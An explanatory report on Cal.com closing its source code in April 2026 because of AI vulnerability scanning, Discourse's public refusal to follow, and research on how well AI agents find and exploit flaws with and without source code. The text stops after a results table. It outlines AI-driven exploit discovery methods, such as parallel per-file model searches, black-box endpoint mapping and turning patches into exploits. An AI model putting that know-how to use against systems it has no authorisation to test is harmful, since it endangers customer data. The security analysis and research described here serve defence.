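# How the open-source community responded to Cal.com's closed-source decision of April 2026

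## What did Cal.com decide, and what reason did it give?

Cal.com makes online scheduling software. Like its competitor Calendly, it lets a user connect a calendar and publish a booking page where other people pick a free slot. For about five years Cal.com developed the product in public, in an online repository where anyone could read the source code and the history of its changes. On Tuesday 14 April 2026 the company announced that it was closing the source of its commercial product and moving development to a private repository. Bailey Pumfleet, co-founder and chief executive, wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (2026) that AI tools can now search public code for security holes, and that he did not want to expose customers' data to attackers who use them. Some readers suspected a business motive, and Discourse, which makes forum software, publicly refused to close its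 own source.

### How Cal.com licensed its code before

Cal.com sells its software mainly as a hosted service, which the company runs on its own servers and customers use over the internet. Customers can also self-host, or run a copy on their own server. Mann, who self-hosts the software, lists the prices in a page of notes titled *Cal.com*: free for individuals, $15 per user per month for teams and $37 for organizations, with a minimum of 30 users for anyone who self-hosts on a paid licence.

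Open source code is published under a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute it. The MIT licence sets almost no conditions, so a company may copy MIT-licensed code into a closed product. The AGPL is stricter and requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer the modified code to that service's users.

Cal.com started out under the MIT licence, when its product was called Calendso. In *Changing to AGPLv3 and introducing the Enterprise Edition*, an undated post from the company's earlier years, Pumfleet wrote that it moved to the AGPL because the product had grown quickly and he had seen big technology companies absorb MIT-licensed projects. He also said that Cal.com would publish the code of its Enterprise Edition, a set of features for large customers that it had kept closed until then.

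He called this step "open-sourcing", though code that people may read but not freely use is usually called "source-available". Anyone could now read the enterprise files, but they had to buy a licence to host their own version of the service with them. Mann quotes the old licence file for these features, under which the software "may only be used in production" by holders of a valid subscription. Keeping the main product open and putting some paid features under a commercial licence is a business model known as open core. A copy of the README (the introductory file of a repository) for *Cal.diy*, the edition that Cal.com left public, applies that label to Cal.com.

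In April 2026, Cal.com described its earlier licensing in two ways that seem to conflict. Pumfleet wrote of the company's five years as open source champions, while Milos Puac told paying customers that the commercial edition had been "source-available" and was now "closed source". *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift*, by Holguin, reported the change in Puac's terms. The old licence files show that each description fits part of the code, because the AGPL core was open source but the public could only read the enterprise folders.

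In June 2025, the website is it really FOSS?, which checks whether products that present themselves as free and open source really are, reviewed the company. Its review, *Cal.com*, found that the AGPL code appeared to rely on the commercial code, so the application did not work as supplied with the open part alone. The review also objected to Cal.com's instruction that anyone who wanted a private copy of the repository should buy a commercial licence, because the AGPL allows private copies. The reviewers have no legal training and warn that they may be wrong, but their findings suggest that the product was not fully open source even before the company closed it.

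In the older post, Pumfleet also expressed a view of security that he later abandoned. He wrote that publishing the enterprise code "also improves the security", because outside researchers could review files that had been closed to them. He credited open source in general with higher quality through "more eyeballs". In 2026 he argued that AI had changed who benefits from reading the code, but he did not call his earlier view mistaken.

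A company that owns the copyright in an AGPL product can close it, because the licence binds only the people who receive the code. Outside contributors own the copyright in what they write, so many projects ask them to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA), which gives the project's owner wider rights over their code, often including the right to change its licence. Versions already published under the AGPL stay under it after the product closes, and anyone who has a copy may use it to start a fork, an independent continuation of the project.

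### The argument of 14 April

Pumfleet first argued that AI has made applications easier to attack. Breaking into one used to take a skilled hacker with years of experience and a good deal of time, and people do not have the patience to check everything. Now an attacker can point an AI model at a public codebase and have it search all the code systematically. He therefore compared publishing code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault".

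Many readers replied within a day that the company could run the same tools on its own code and fix what they find. Pumfleet did not raise this objection in those words, but his next point bears on it. He wrote that a wave of startups now sells AI vulnerability scanning, the use of a language model or agent to search software for security flaws, and that each of their products turns up different flaws. Cal.com therefore could not take a clean result from any one scanner as a sign that its software was secure. This point matters most to the argument, because a company could scan, repair and stay open if one tool found everything. Since the tools find different flaws, an attacker using another one may find what the company's own scans missed.

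Pumfleet made the same point a month later on stage in Vancouver, in a conversation that Tailscale's chief executive posted on his blog (apenwarr, 2026, *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). He said that two AI models give different reviews of the same code change, and that Cal.com had found no single authority that could tell it whether an application was secure.

Given this uncertainty, he argued, Cal.com could either stay open and accept a growing risk to customer data or close the code and reduce that risk. He conceded that closure was "not a perfect solution". He wrote twice that it was the right course "for now" and hoped that Cal.com could one day return to open source, but he set no date or condition for that return.

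The post contains little evidence from Cal.com itself. Pumfleet reported no attack on the company that began with its public code, did not say how many flaws scanners had found there, and did not estimate how much safer closing the code would make anyone. Companies have reasons to keep such details private, and a list of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. Still, his argument rested on a general trend and a single example from someone else's software.

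Outside the company blog he put things more sharply. "Open source is dead," he posted on LinkedIn the next day, according to FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree*. That sits oddly with what he told Steven Vaughan-Nichols of the technology site ZDNET, in an interview that Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* excerpts at length. There he said that the company still loved open source and would open the code again if the situation changed. (ZDNET dates the founding of Cal.com to 2022, a year later than Pumfleet's "five years" would put it.)

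Pumfleet added in the interview that the model Claude Opus could comb through the code for flaws, and that a hundred times more hackers were now studying the blueprint. The excerpt gives no source for that figure. Peer Richelsen, the other co-founder, said that open source security had always relied on people to find and fix problems, and that attackers were now using AI to exploit that openness. The company also passed on a claim by the head of Hex Security, a security firm, that open applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit than closed ones. Pumfleet also said, "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company." The blog post has nothing quite like this statement, which is about where the company wants to spend its effort. One can accept it without believing that closed code is much harder to attack.

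### What stayed public

Cal.com kept some of its code public. It renamed its old public repository Cal.diy, removed the commercial features and changed the licence from the AGPL back to MIT. According to Williams in *Moving to closed-source*, the company's account of the engineering work, the repository still has the scheduling engine, the booking pages, the framework for plugging in other apps, and the current version of the programming interface (API). That covers the essentials for one person who wants to share a calendar. It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* also lists calendar connections, video calls and automatic notices to other programs among the remaining features.

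The losses fall on groups and businesses. These are the main ones:

| Missing from Cal.diy | What it does in the commercial product |
|---|---|
| Teams and Organizations | Lets colleagues share availability, take bookings as a group and manage permissions |
| SAML single sign-on | Lets staff log in through their employer's account system |
| Workflows | Sends reminders and follow-ups automatically |
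| Routing Forms | Asks visitors questions and directs them to the right person or page |
| Insights | Shows analytics and reports on bookings |

Williams also lists instant booking, AI phone calls, booking audit logs and the entire older API among the removals. He says the deleted features apply only to Cal.com as a managed service, which is hard to reconcile with the company having also sold them to self-hosting customers.

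Former Cal.com interns maintain Cal.diy, while the company's own engineers work on the commercial product. Nobody offers a hosted version of Cal.diy. Its README opens with a warning to use the software at one's own risk, and calls it "strictly recommended for personal, non-production use". The maintainers thus advise businesses against using it for real customers or real work, and in the next lines refer them to Cal.com's sales page.

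Cal.diy also differs from the code Cal.com runs for its customers. Pumfleet wrote that the production code had "significantly diverged", with major rewrites of authentication and data handling. For a time the company maintained both a public and a private repository, and Williams says engineers copied security fixes made in either one to the other. He is describing the period before the handover and doesn't promise that the practice will continue.

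On 14 April Cal.com hid its newer and future code, but the product's earlier code remains largely public. The copy of the Cal.diy repository whose README uses the term "Open Core" holds 16,478 commits, or recorded changes, covering years of development. Holguin reports that enterprise customers who host the software themselves get the commercial code through a private repository, so some people outside the company can still read it.

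### Mythos Preview and the bug in the announcement

Pumfleet's one concrete example came from week-old research. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding security flaws and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme of the same name that gave selected defenders access to the model, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open source security groups.

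*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method that gives some substance to Pumfleet's word "systematically". The researchers placed a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. The researchers counted thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Human experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181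 times.

One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually strict security. The bug was in the code that tracks which pieces of a network transmission have arrived, and an attacker anywhere on the network could crash the machine by sending malformed messages. Carlini and colleagues found it during a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

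Pumfleet described the case as a 27-year-old vulnerability "in the BSD kernel", for which AI "generated working exploits in a matter of hours". BSD is a family of operating systems, each with its own kernel (the central part that controls the machine), and It's FOSS pointed out that the bug was in one of them, OpenBSD. The claim about exploits seems to come from a different finding, in which Mythos Preview took several hours to produce an exploit for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another BSD system. That exploit gave an attacker complete control of a server, while the OpenBSD bug could only crash a machine.

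OpenBSD (2026) had also already patched the flaw on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement and almost three weeks before Cal.com's. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, adds that the fix took three lines of code and thinks that probably nobody had ever exploited the flaw in practice.

Even with these corrections, the example supports much of Pumfleet's argument. A model had read public code and found a flaw that human reviewers had missed for decades, in a project that takes security more seriously than most. It is weaker evidence about a product like Cal.com. The flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD were errors in how an operating system handles memory, whereas Cal.com is a web application, where the dangerous mistakes more often concern who may log in and who may see which data. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found flaws of this kind, including ways around a login. They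 gave no details because none of the ones they had reported had been fixed yet, so outsiders in April had little way to examine the evidence most relevant to Cal.com.

It is not entirely clear whether Mythos Preview prompted the decision. The dates and the example suggest that it did, but Vaughan-Nichols lists among the main points of the ZDNET article that the move was not about Mythos and that the risk came from modern AI tools in general. That fits Pumfleet's mention of Claude Opus, a model that anyone could buy access to. In Vancouver, Pumfleet gave Mythos more weight. He said that it might be able to break his code completely, and that he had no good way to prepare because he did not have access to it. He also expected someone, perhaps a Chinese laboratory, to release a comparable model before long for anyone to download. Anthropic has since widened access through a three-tier programme,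 opened in October 2026, that security professionals can apply to and that includes a newer Mythos model.

Anthropic's researchers expected defenders to have the advantage eventually, as happened with earlier automated testing tools, but thought that attackers might have it in the short term and that the transition could be "tumultuous". Someone who accepts both predictions could believe, as Pumfleet did, that closing the code makes sense for now and that opening it may make sense again later. The researchers did not recommend closing code, and Project Glasswing was partly intended to help open source projects repair their code in the open.

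### Obscurity and Kerckhoffs's principle

FOSS Force and many Slashdot commenters called Cal.com's decision "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by relying on attackers not knowing how it works. Security engineers nearly always use the phrase as a criticism.

The reproach goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military codes, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. He reasoned that an army can quickly replace a stolen key but cannot easily replace a method that every signals officer has learned. Applied to software, Kerckhoffs's principle means that engineers should design as though the attacker had already read the source code, and keep secret only what is small and easy to change, such as passwords and encryption keys.

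Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, but a company can follow the principle and still keep its code private as an extra layer of protection. Kerckhoffs also did not have in mind the kind of flaw that worried Pumfleet, a mistake in the code that its own developers don't know about. One Slashdot commenter made this distinction in Cal.com's defence, arguing that the old warning is about locks that work only while their mechanism is secret, and that an undiscovered bug may well be harder to find for someone who cannot read the code. Neither the principle nor Pumfleet's post shows how much harder it would be for an AI model with access to the running service.

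## What did Discourse answer?

Discourse makes forum software. Like Cal.com before its decision, it sells a hosted web application that customers can also host themselves, and anyone can read the code. Within about two days of Pumfleet's announcement, one of Discourse's founders rejected Cal.com's reasoning in a blog post titled *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source* and promised to keep the code public.

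Sam Saffron wrote the post. Its author calls the founders "Jeff, Robin, and I", and *Discourse in 2027* (Discourse, 2026) names them as Jeff Atwood, Robin Ward and Sam Saffron. A short summary by daily.dev, *Discourse is not going closed source*, also credits Saffron. The post was online by 16 April. A news feed item about it, onpagenews' *Discourse Clarifies It Is Not Going Closed Source* (2026), has a time stamp from late that evening, although it wrongly describes the post as a denial of rumours about Discourse itself. Kostka's *Discourse wird nicht Closed Source* (2026), the eighth message in the forum thread under the post, dates from 17 April.

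Saffron wrote that more than 22,000 communities use Discourse, from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. The founders launched it in 2013 and have developed it in public ever since under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2). Anyone who distributes a modified copy of GPLv2 software must pass on the source code under the same terms. Unlike the AGPL, GPLv2 does not require people to share the source code if they only run a modified version as an online service, so Discourse gives rival hosting companies more freedom than Cal.com used to give its rivals.

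### The argument for staying open

Saffron agreed with Pumfleet about the threat but not about the remedy. He wrote that AI had changed how fast people can discover vulnerabilities, and that over the previous few months his own team had used GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix many old flaws in Discourse. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were worried enough to release GPT-5.4-Cyber and Mythos cautiously.

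Saffron argued that closing the repository hides little of a web application. Part of the program runs on the company's servers, but the visitor's browser downloads and runs another part, which includes the JavaScript code, some of the checks on what users type, and the format of requests sent to the server. An attacker can study that part without the repository, and AI makes this much easier. AI systems can also do black-box testing, which means looking for flaws by using the running system without seeing its source code. Saffron conceded that closure may hide "some server-side implementation detail". This may be a bigger concession than it sounds, because the code that decides who may log in and who may see which data normally runs on the server.

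He then argued that closing the code hurts defenders more than attackers. It prevents outside contributors and independent researchers from scanning the code, leaving only the company's staff to do so, while attackers can still probe the product from outside. He did not promise that defenders would always find flaws in open code first.

How much outsiders add depends on how many of them look and what they report. Saffron wrote that hundreds of outside developers had contributed security patches to Discourse, but he did not say what share of its flaws they had found. He also cited Linux, which attackers and defenders both examine constantly and which he thinks is stronger as a result. Few products get nearly as much attention, and a scheduling tool or a forum may get much less.

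Saffron also wrote that developers who know strangers will read their code have a reason to find its flaws early, while developers of closed code may think they are safe because nobody can look. This is a plausible account of how developers behave, but a closed company could scan its code just as thoroughly as an open one, and it would then lose only the outside help.

Saffron also said that in 13 years Discourse had seen no evidence that public code made it less secure. Usually, someone reported a flaw privately, and the company quickly shipped a fix and published a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. But most of those years came before AI models could search a large codebase for flaws, and Pumfleet claimed that the models had changed the situation. The last few months of Discourse's record are therefore more relevant than the rest, and Saffron described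 them in some detail.

He did not address Pumfleet's argument that AI scanners each find different flaws, which is the hardest part of Cal.com's case to answer. Discourse had used three models and planned to use a fourth, which suggests that it also did not expect any one model to find everything.

### What Saffron attributed to Cal.com

Saffron summarized Cal.com's position as the claim that AI has made open source too dangerous for companies that sell hosted software. In his announcement, Pumfleet made a narrower claim about the risk to Cal.com's own application and customers. Saffron's summary is closer to Pumfleet's LinkedIn remark that open source is dead, which Saffron seems to have had in mind when he wrote near the end of his reply that "Open source isn't dead."

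Saffron quoted Cal.com's announcement as saying that closing the code "is not a rejection of what open source gave us". He answered that a company cannot take five years of contributions from a community, shut that community out and still call itself grateful. The quoted words do not appear in the announcement as Pumfleet had it online on 22 April, or in another copy of the same text. The nearest sentence there is "we still care deeply about open source". The quotation may come from the video that accompanied Pumfleet's post, from another company statement, or from a first version of the announcement that Cal.com edited within the week. Saffron's complaint about gratitude doesn't depend on the quotation, since Pumfleet did express pride in the company's open source past.

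Saffron said he did not think Cal.com was acting in bad faith, though he suspected that business pressures lay behind the security argument. He also felt that Discourse owed others the same openness it had received from the open projects it runs on, such as the programming language Ruby, the web framework Rails and the database PostgreSQL.

### How Discourse scans its own code

The post's account of how Discourse looks for flaws is probably its most useful part for other software companies. The team runs a search every release cycle, and each one lasts several days. In April it was using GPT-5.4 at a setting that gives the model more computation for each problem, and it planned to use Claude Opus 4.7 next.

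The search starts with the controllers. In a Rails web application, a controller is code that receives a certain kind of request from the browser, such as to log in or open a private message, and determines the response. The scanning program loops through Discourse's hundreds of controllers and has the model check each one separately for vulnerabilities. This produces a list of candidates, many of which may be false alarms.

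An AI agent then has to prove that each candidate is a real flaw. It works inside a container, an isolated environment that holds a complete running copy of Discourse, and writes a test. A test is a short program that checks whether the software behaves as it should, for instance by refusing a user without permission. If the flaw is real, the test fails. A candidate that the agent cannot demonstrate this way does not count as an issue.

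Only flaws with a failing test go to a human. The agent also drafts a patch while working on the test, so the engineer has a demonstration of the problem and a possible fix to check. Once a fix is ready, Discourse can deploy it within hours to every forum it hosts. The team also reports flaws it finds in Discourse's open source dependencies and contributes fixes.

The first stage of the procedure resembles what Carlini and colleagues did with Mythos Preview, except that they had another copy of the model judge the reports. A failing test is a stricter filter than a model's opinion because it demonstrates the flaw in running software. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a similar commercial scanner, which tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment where possible and then proposes a patch. OpenAI reported that false alarms fell by more than half during the trial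 period.

The test keeps engineers from wasting time on flaws that do not exist. It does not help find flaws that the first search misses, which were Pumfleet's worry. Examining the controllers one at a time may also make it harder to notice mistakes that arise only when several parts of the program work together, although the post is too brief to show whether the team catches those another way. Saffron wrote that an attacker's AI would find the same kinds of flaws as these scans, and that Discourse patches them first. He gave no evidence that Discourse is first, and any company would find that difficult to know.

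Besides scanning, Discourse limits how fast anyone can send requests, runs some code in isolation, and gives each part of the system only the access it needs, so that an attacker who finds a flaw can do less with it.

### Fifty fixes and a fifty-dollar scan

Saffron wrote that the latest monthly release had included fixes for 50 security issues that these scans had found. He must have meant the March release, since *April 2026 monthly release* (Taylor, 2026) announced the next one on 28 April. The Discourse changelog lists 17 security fixes for a patch release earlier in the year, so 50 was a lot even for a company already making many such fixes. Saffron did not say how serious the 50 were or how long they had been in the code.

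The number of flaws can also be read in Pumfleet's favour. Discourse's code had been public for 13 years, with a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws) and professional audits, yet dozens of flaws remained. Discourse's own staff found them using AI models that they could also have used on a private repository. The fixes are good evidence that AI scanning helps a defender who makes the effort, but weaker evidence that the code has to be public for it to help.

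The scans were also cheap. Saffron estimated that OpenAI would charge about $2,000 at retail prices to scan all of Discourse, while the same scan cost about $50 on a $200-a-month subscription. He attributed the difference to heavy subsidies by the AI companies. A year earlier, Discourse had spent tens of thousands of dollars on security scans by outside firms, and he thought the AI scans were significantly better.

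OpenAI and Anthropic also offer plans for open source projects, which lower the cost further. OpenAI's programme for maintainers includes free ChatGPT accounts and access to the Codex Security scanner. A company that closes its code may lose this help. But an attacker can also download Discourse and buy the same $200 subscription, so the low price helps defenders only if they use the tools before attackers do and keep using them.

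Saffron cited the launch figures for Codex Security to show how much AI scanners can find. In 30 days of trials, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, which he called a "staggering volume". OpenAI gave the same numbers, but added that critical issues appeared in fewer than one commit in a thousand, to show that its tool did not raise too many alarms. Critical and high-severity findings together come to roughly one for every hundred commits.

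These figures come from a company that sells a scanner, and they are counts of the tool's findings, not of successful attacks. The scanned repositories belonged to trial users, including the hardware maker Netgear, so the sample was not purely open source. The figures support Saffron and Pumfleet's shared premise that AI finds flaws in large numbers, but they have no bearing on whether a company should publish its code.

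Saffron did not use a more relevant part of OpenAI's launch post, which lists vulnerabilities that Codex Security found in named open source projects, with their CVE numbers. Several are in software with user accounts. One allowed a way around two-factor login in Gogs, a program for hosting code repositories. Another kept old sessions active after a user changed the password. Anthropic had withheld the details of the login flaws that Mythos Preview found, but anyone could look up the OpenAI examples. They show that AI was finding such flaws in public code before Cal.com closed its own.

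### The paused bounties

Saffron argued that outside researchers are important to defending open code, and he praised them warmly. He wrote that Discourse's bug bounty works better because the code is public, so researchers can study the software properly without reconstructing it from outside. In the same section, he announced that Discourse had paused its cash rewards.

He explained that bounties dated from a time when people found flaws relatively rarely. With AI, people find many more, which he welcomed because it helps defenders, but it is also much harder to decide fairly who should get paid for what. Discourse still takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others.

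Other organizations had the same trouble. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the shared Internet Bug Bounty programme because AI was producing reports faster than recipients could sort them and fix the bugs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had withdrawn in January because they were getting too many reports, and Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. Maintainers who spoke to OpenAI complained more about the number of bad reports than about a shortage of reports.

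The pause weakens Saffron's argument that many outsiders help defend the software, at least for now. Some of those researchers were working for the money, and a team that receives a hundred poor reports may take longer to get to the good one. The pause doesn't refute the argument, because people also report flaws for reputation or because they use the software themselves.

### Replies in the forum

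Discourse opened a thread for the post on its own forum. By late June, the thread had 19 replies and about 4,900 views, according to the forum's topic list. Most commenters use the software, at least one works for the company, and nearly everyone was pleased. Nobody argued for closing code, so the thread is a poor guide to opinion among developers generally.

Some replies in the thread under the post (Discourse, 2026) went beyond thanks. One user pointed out that closing a repository doesn't fix the undiscovered flaws already in the code, and that it stops the community from helping with them. Another asked why a company that thinks open source is dead still builds on it. A third added that Cal.com inherits the vulnerabilities of the open source software it runs on, and that the public will keep learning about those whatever the company does with its own code. This limits what closing the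 code can protect, although the point doesn't address the code Cal.com writes itself.

One user who had enjoyed the post accepted that AI finds flaws very quickly, but wondered whether danger was the main reason Anthropic had held back Mythos, and linked to an essay on the question by the security expert Bruce Schneier. The same user noticed that Saffron had made his argument about the weakness of obscurity in two very similar paragraphs. Others suspected that Cal.com had planned its move before Mythos appeared.

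The most practical suggestion came from a user who asked for security updates that install automatically on self-hosted forums, separately from other changes. Another user replied with a link to reasons against it. Saffron's promise of fixes within hours applies to the forums that Discourse hosts. People who host their own have to notice an update and install it, and once a fix is public, attackers can read it to learn what was wrong.

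This had already caused friction in March, when a self-hosting user came across a release more or less by accident and started a thread titled *v2026.3.0-latest.1 has 33 security fixes, is already 6 days old*. Discourse no longer posted releases in its announcements area, and the user called this one a "stealth release". A member of the Discourse team replied that releases now appear on a separate site, and took the request for forum notices back to the team.

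A group of technology co-operatives, whose forum also runs on Discourse, had a thread there with the same title as Saffron's post, *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*. One member wrote that software projects of every size should now assume somebody is examining their code closely, because criminal organizations can search for flaws much more easily. Small projects used to be able to hope that nobody would bother. Saffron and Pumfleet would probably both accept the point, but a project run by a few volunteers is less likely than Discourse to have a team that can check and repair 50 flaws in a month.

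### Cal.com's side

Nobody replied on Cal.com's behalf in the Discourse thread. Pumfleet defended the decision in the May conversation in Vancouver that apenwarr transcribed, but nobody there mentioned Discourse. The other guest, Tailscale's chief executive Avery Pennarun, took a position close to Saffron's. He said that most software has never had a security review, and that AI tools can now check every change a developer makes. He therefore expected software to become harder to attack, provided people care enough about security to use the tools, which he admitted was "a stretch".

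Saffron was extremely confident that scanning would get cheaper and better, but Pennarun was less hopeful about the cost. He thought the best models would become more expensive, because there are too few chips to run them, while models about a year behind would become very cheap. Makers of software that everybody depends on would then have to pay heavily for the best defence. People who write small tools for themselves or a few colleagues could never afford it, so he recommended keeping those tools off the public internet. Cal.com and Discourse can't do that, because their customers need strangers to be able to reach their pages.

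Saffron had written that the key question about AI scanners was who gets to use them, and his answer depended on how many people can read the code. In Vancouver, Pumfleet focused on who can get the model. Cal.com did not have Mythos, and he suggested that governments might make access more equal, perhaps through export controls or new laws, as they do when they regulate stock markets. Saffron's team, however, had found its 50 flaws with a model that anyone could pay for.

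## How much does hiding source code slow an attacker who uses AI?

Pumfleet thought hiding Cal.com's code would make its customers' data safer, while Saffron thought it would barely hinder attackers. Neither had measurements. In September and October 2026, two research groups published experiments in which AI agents attacked the same applications with and without the source code. The agents did better with the code, but by far less than the "5-10x" that Cal.com had passed on to ZDNET in April.

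### What stays visible

Outsiders can still see much of a hosted service after its repository closes. Browsers download part of the program, as Saffron pointed out, and anyone can watch the requests a page sends to the server. They can also open a free Cal.com account and see how the service reacts to unusual input.

In *Open Source Died Yesterday. AI Killed It. What Replaces It Is Worse*, a post on a personal blog, Rentier Digital describes using a browser's built-in developer tools to map 27 undocumented endpoints in Ghost, a publishing program, in 17 minutes. Endpoints are the addresses at which a server accepts particular kinds of request. Rentier Digital says the same method worked on three commercial products, but published only the Ghost test. An attacker with such a map knows which requests the server accepts, but still has to work out the rules for granting them.

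Attackers can still read the old public copies of Cal.com's code and the open source software its product is built on, including the web framework Next.js.

Attackers can no longer read the current server code, including every change the company has made to it since the closure. A flaw in Graylog, a program for managing system logs, shows why that matters. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Graylog let ordinary users create access tokens for themselves but failed to check whose account a new token was for, so a user could get a token with an administrator's powers. Someone reading the server code can notice the missing check, but an outsider has to think of requesting a token for another account, because the server's reply looks the same whether or not the request is legitimate.

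### The case for hiding the code

The best argument for Cal.com's decision starts with the extra work of finding vulnerabilities without the source code. An attacker with the code can divide up the search, as Anthropic's researchers did when they gave each copy of Mythos Preview a different file. Without the code, an AI agent first has to discover the product's features, create the accounts and bookings it needs to try them, and infer the rules from the server's replies.

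Hiding the code also changes where an attacker has to work. Anyone with the complete code can install a private copy, attack it for weeks, and contact the real service only once they have something that works. Without the code, they have to experiment on Cal.com's own servers, where the company can log and limit their requests and block the sender. A patient attacker can go slowly or spread the requests over many accounts, but that takes longer.

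Finally, a defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Some Slashdot commenters added that an attacker loses very little when an AI agent's attack fails, whereas a bad AI-written fix can open a new hole or destroy customers' data. Defenders also have to repeat their checks whenever a better model comes out, and finish before an attacker does.

For this argument to work, closed code only has to be harder to attack than open code by enough that some attackers give up or choose another target.

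### "5-10x easier to exploit"

The figure Cal.com passed on came from Huzaifa Ahmad, chief executive of Hex Security, which sells security testing by AI agents. In the ZDNET excerpt on Slashdot, he does not say what he measured.

In *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, an undated guest post on Cal.com's own blog, Ahmad gives a much smaller figure. Hex Security ran its agents on a public set of test applications from XBOW, another AI security company. The agents detected approximately 20% more vulnerabilities with the source code than in black-box testing. Ahmad adds that Hex Security sees the same gap in real systems, but gives no number.

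The post also includes results from Hex Security's tests of live systems at 28 companies over 90 days. The agents found about 2,000 vulnerabilities, with a median of 15 per scan, and 65.1% of scans found at least one critical flaw. Many of the flaws involved missing logins or access to other users' data, which are serious risks for a scheduling service. But Ahmad does not separate companies with open code from those with closed code, so the two groups can't be compared.

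He may have meant something other than the number of flaws found. If an attacker with the code found only 20% more flaws but found each one in a fifth of the time, "5-10x easier" would be a fair description. He published no times or costs that would show this, and no other data or method supports the claim. The one comparison he published suggests a much smaller advantage. He also wrote in the post that being closed source "doesn't make you safe by default", which is much more cautious than the statement Cal.com gave to the press.

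### The Apple II program

FOSS Force argued that AI had made security through obscurity even weaker. Its example was a 1986 Apple IIe program that had been printed as machine code, without source code. According to an article by Gregory Kurtzer, whose company is behind the Rocky Linux operating system, an AI model reconstructed the program's logic from the machine code and added labels and comments. The model then audited the program and found that one routine didn't check the result of a search. FOSS Force called this a security hole, though Kurtzer, in the passage it quotes, calls it only "a subtle bug".

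Modern software is harder to analyze than a small program from 1986, but AI agents have found vulnerabilities in it without the source code too. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports that AI agents found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows components using only the compiled programs. The researchers disclosed all of them to Microsoft and earned $203,000 in bounties.

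Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could turn security patches into exploits. The model produced working exploits for 8 of 18 patches (44%) for Firefox, whose source code is public, and 8 of 21 patches (38%) for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not. The similar rates suggest that a company that ships software to its users in compiled form can no longer expect this to hide much about how the software works. They don't show that source code is useless to an attacker, because the two programs are very different and a patch already shows roughly where to look.

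Cal.com runs its commercial product on its own servers, so visitors to a booking page never receive the program that handles their booking. An attacker can download Windows or type in an Apple II program from a magazine and have AI read the machine code, but has no machine code from Cal.com's servers to give it. Several Slashdot commenters pointed this out when others predicted that AI would soon make all software readable.

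Attackers can still read the code that runs in the browser, which was never secret. They could also get the commercial code that Cal.com gives to enterprise customers who host it themselves, if a customer passes it on or a thief steals it from one. The secrecy of that code therefore depends on the least careful company that holds a copy, but it is still much better protected than code in a public repository.

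### Agents with and without the code

Strix's *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026), published the day after the announcement, argued that AI agents can find complex flaws by using a live service, without seeing its repository. This is a better argument against Cal.com than the example of the Apple II program. Strix, which makes an open source AI tool for security testing, had reported vulnerabilities to Cal.com over the previous weeks, and some were still unpatched. It did not say whether its agents had used the source code to find them, so the case does not show how much the code helped.

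AI agents can find flaws without seeing the source code, but their success depends heavily on how people set them up. For *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues built five realistic web applications containing 118 known flaws and gave general-purpose models ordinary user accounts. The models found only 4 to 8% of the flaws, or 10 to 19% with extra security tools. When agents followed professional testers' methods, detection rates within individual families of flaws rose above 50%. The researchers develop security models themselves, so they have an interest in showing that general-purpose ones fall short. Still, the results suggest that a well-organized attacker without the code may do better than a careless one who has it.

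Yang and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to Cal.com. They collected 132 real flaws disclosed in open source software between January 2025 and March 2026. All were business-logic flaws, in which the program runs as written but breaks a rule specific to that application, such as who may read whose records. This kind of flaw is a risk for a scheduling service, unlike the memory errors in OpenBSD and FreeBSD.

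The researchers set up a running copy of each vulnerable application and gave six AI agents one attempt at each flaw without the source code and one attempt with it. An attempt could last 20 minutes and cost up to $5. To stop the models from simply remembering published flaws, the researchers disguised the software by changing product names and other identifying details. Hidden checks recorded whether an agent had actually broken the rule in question. These were the success rates:

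| Model behind the agent | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
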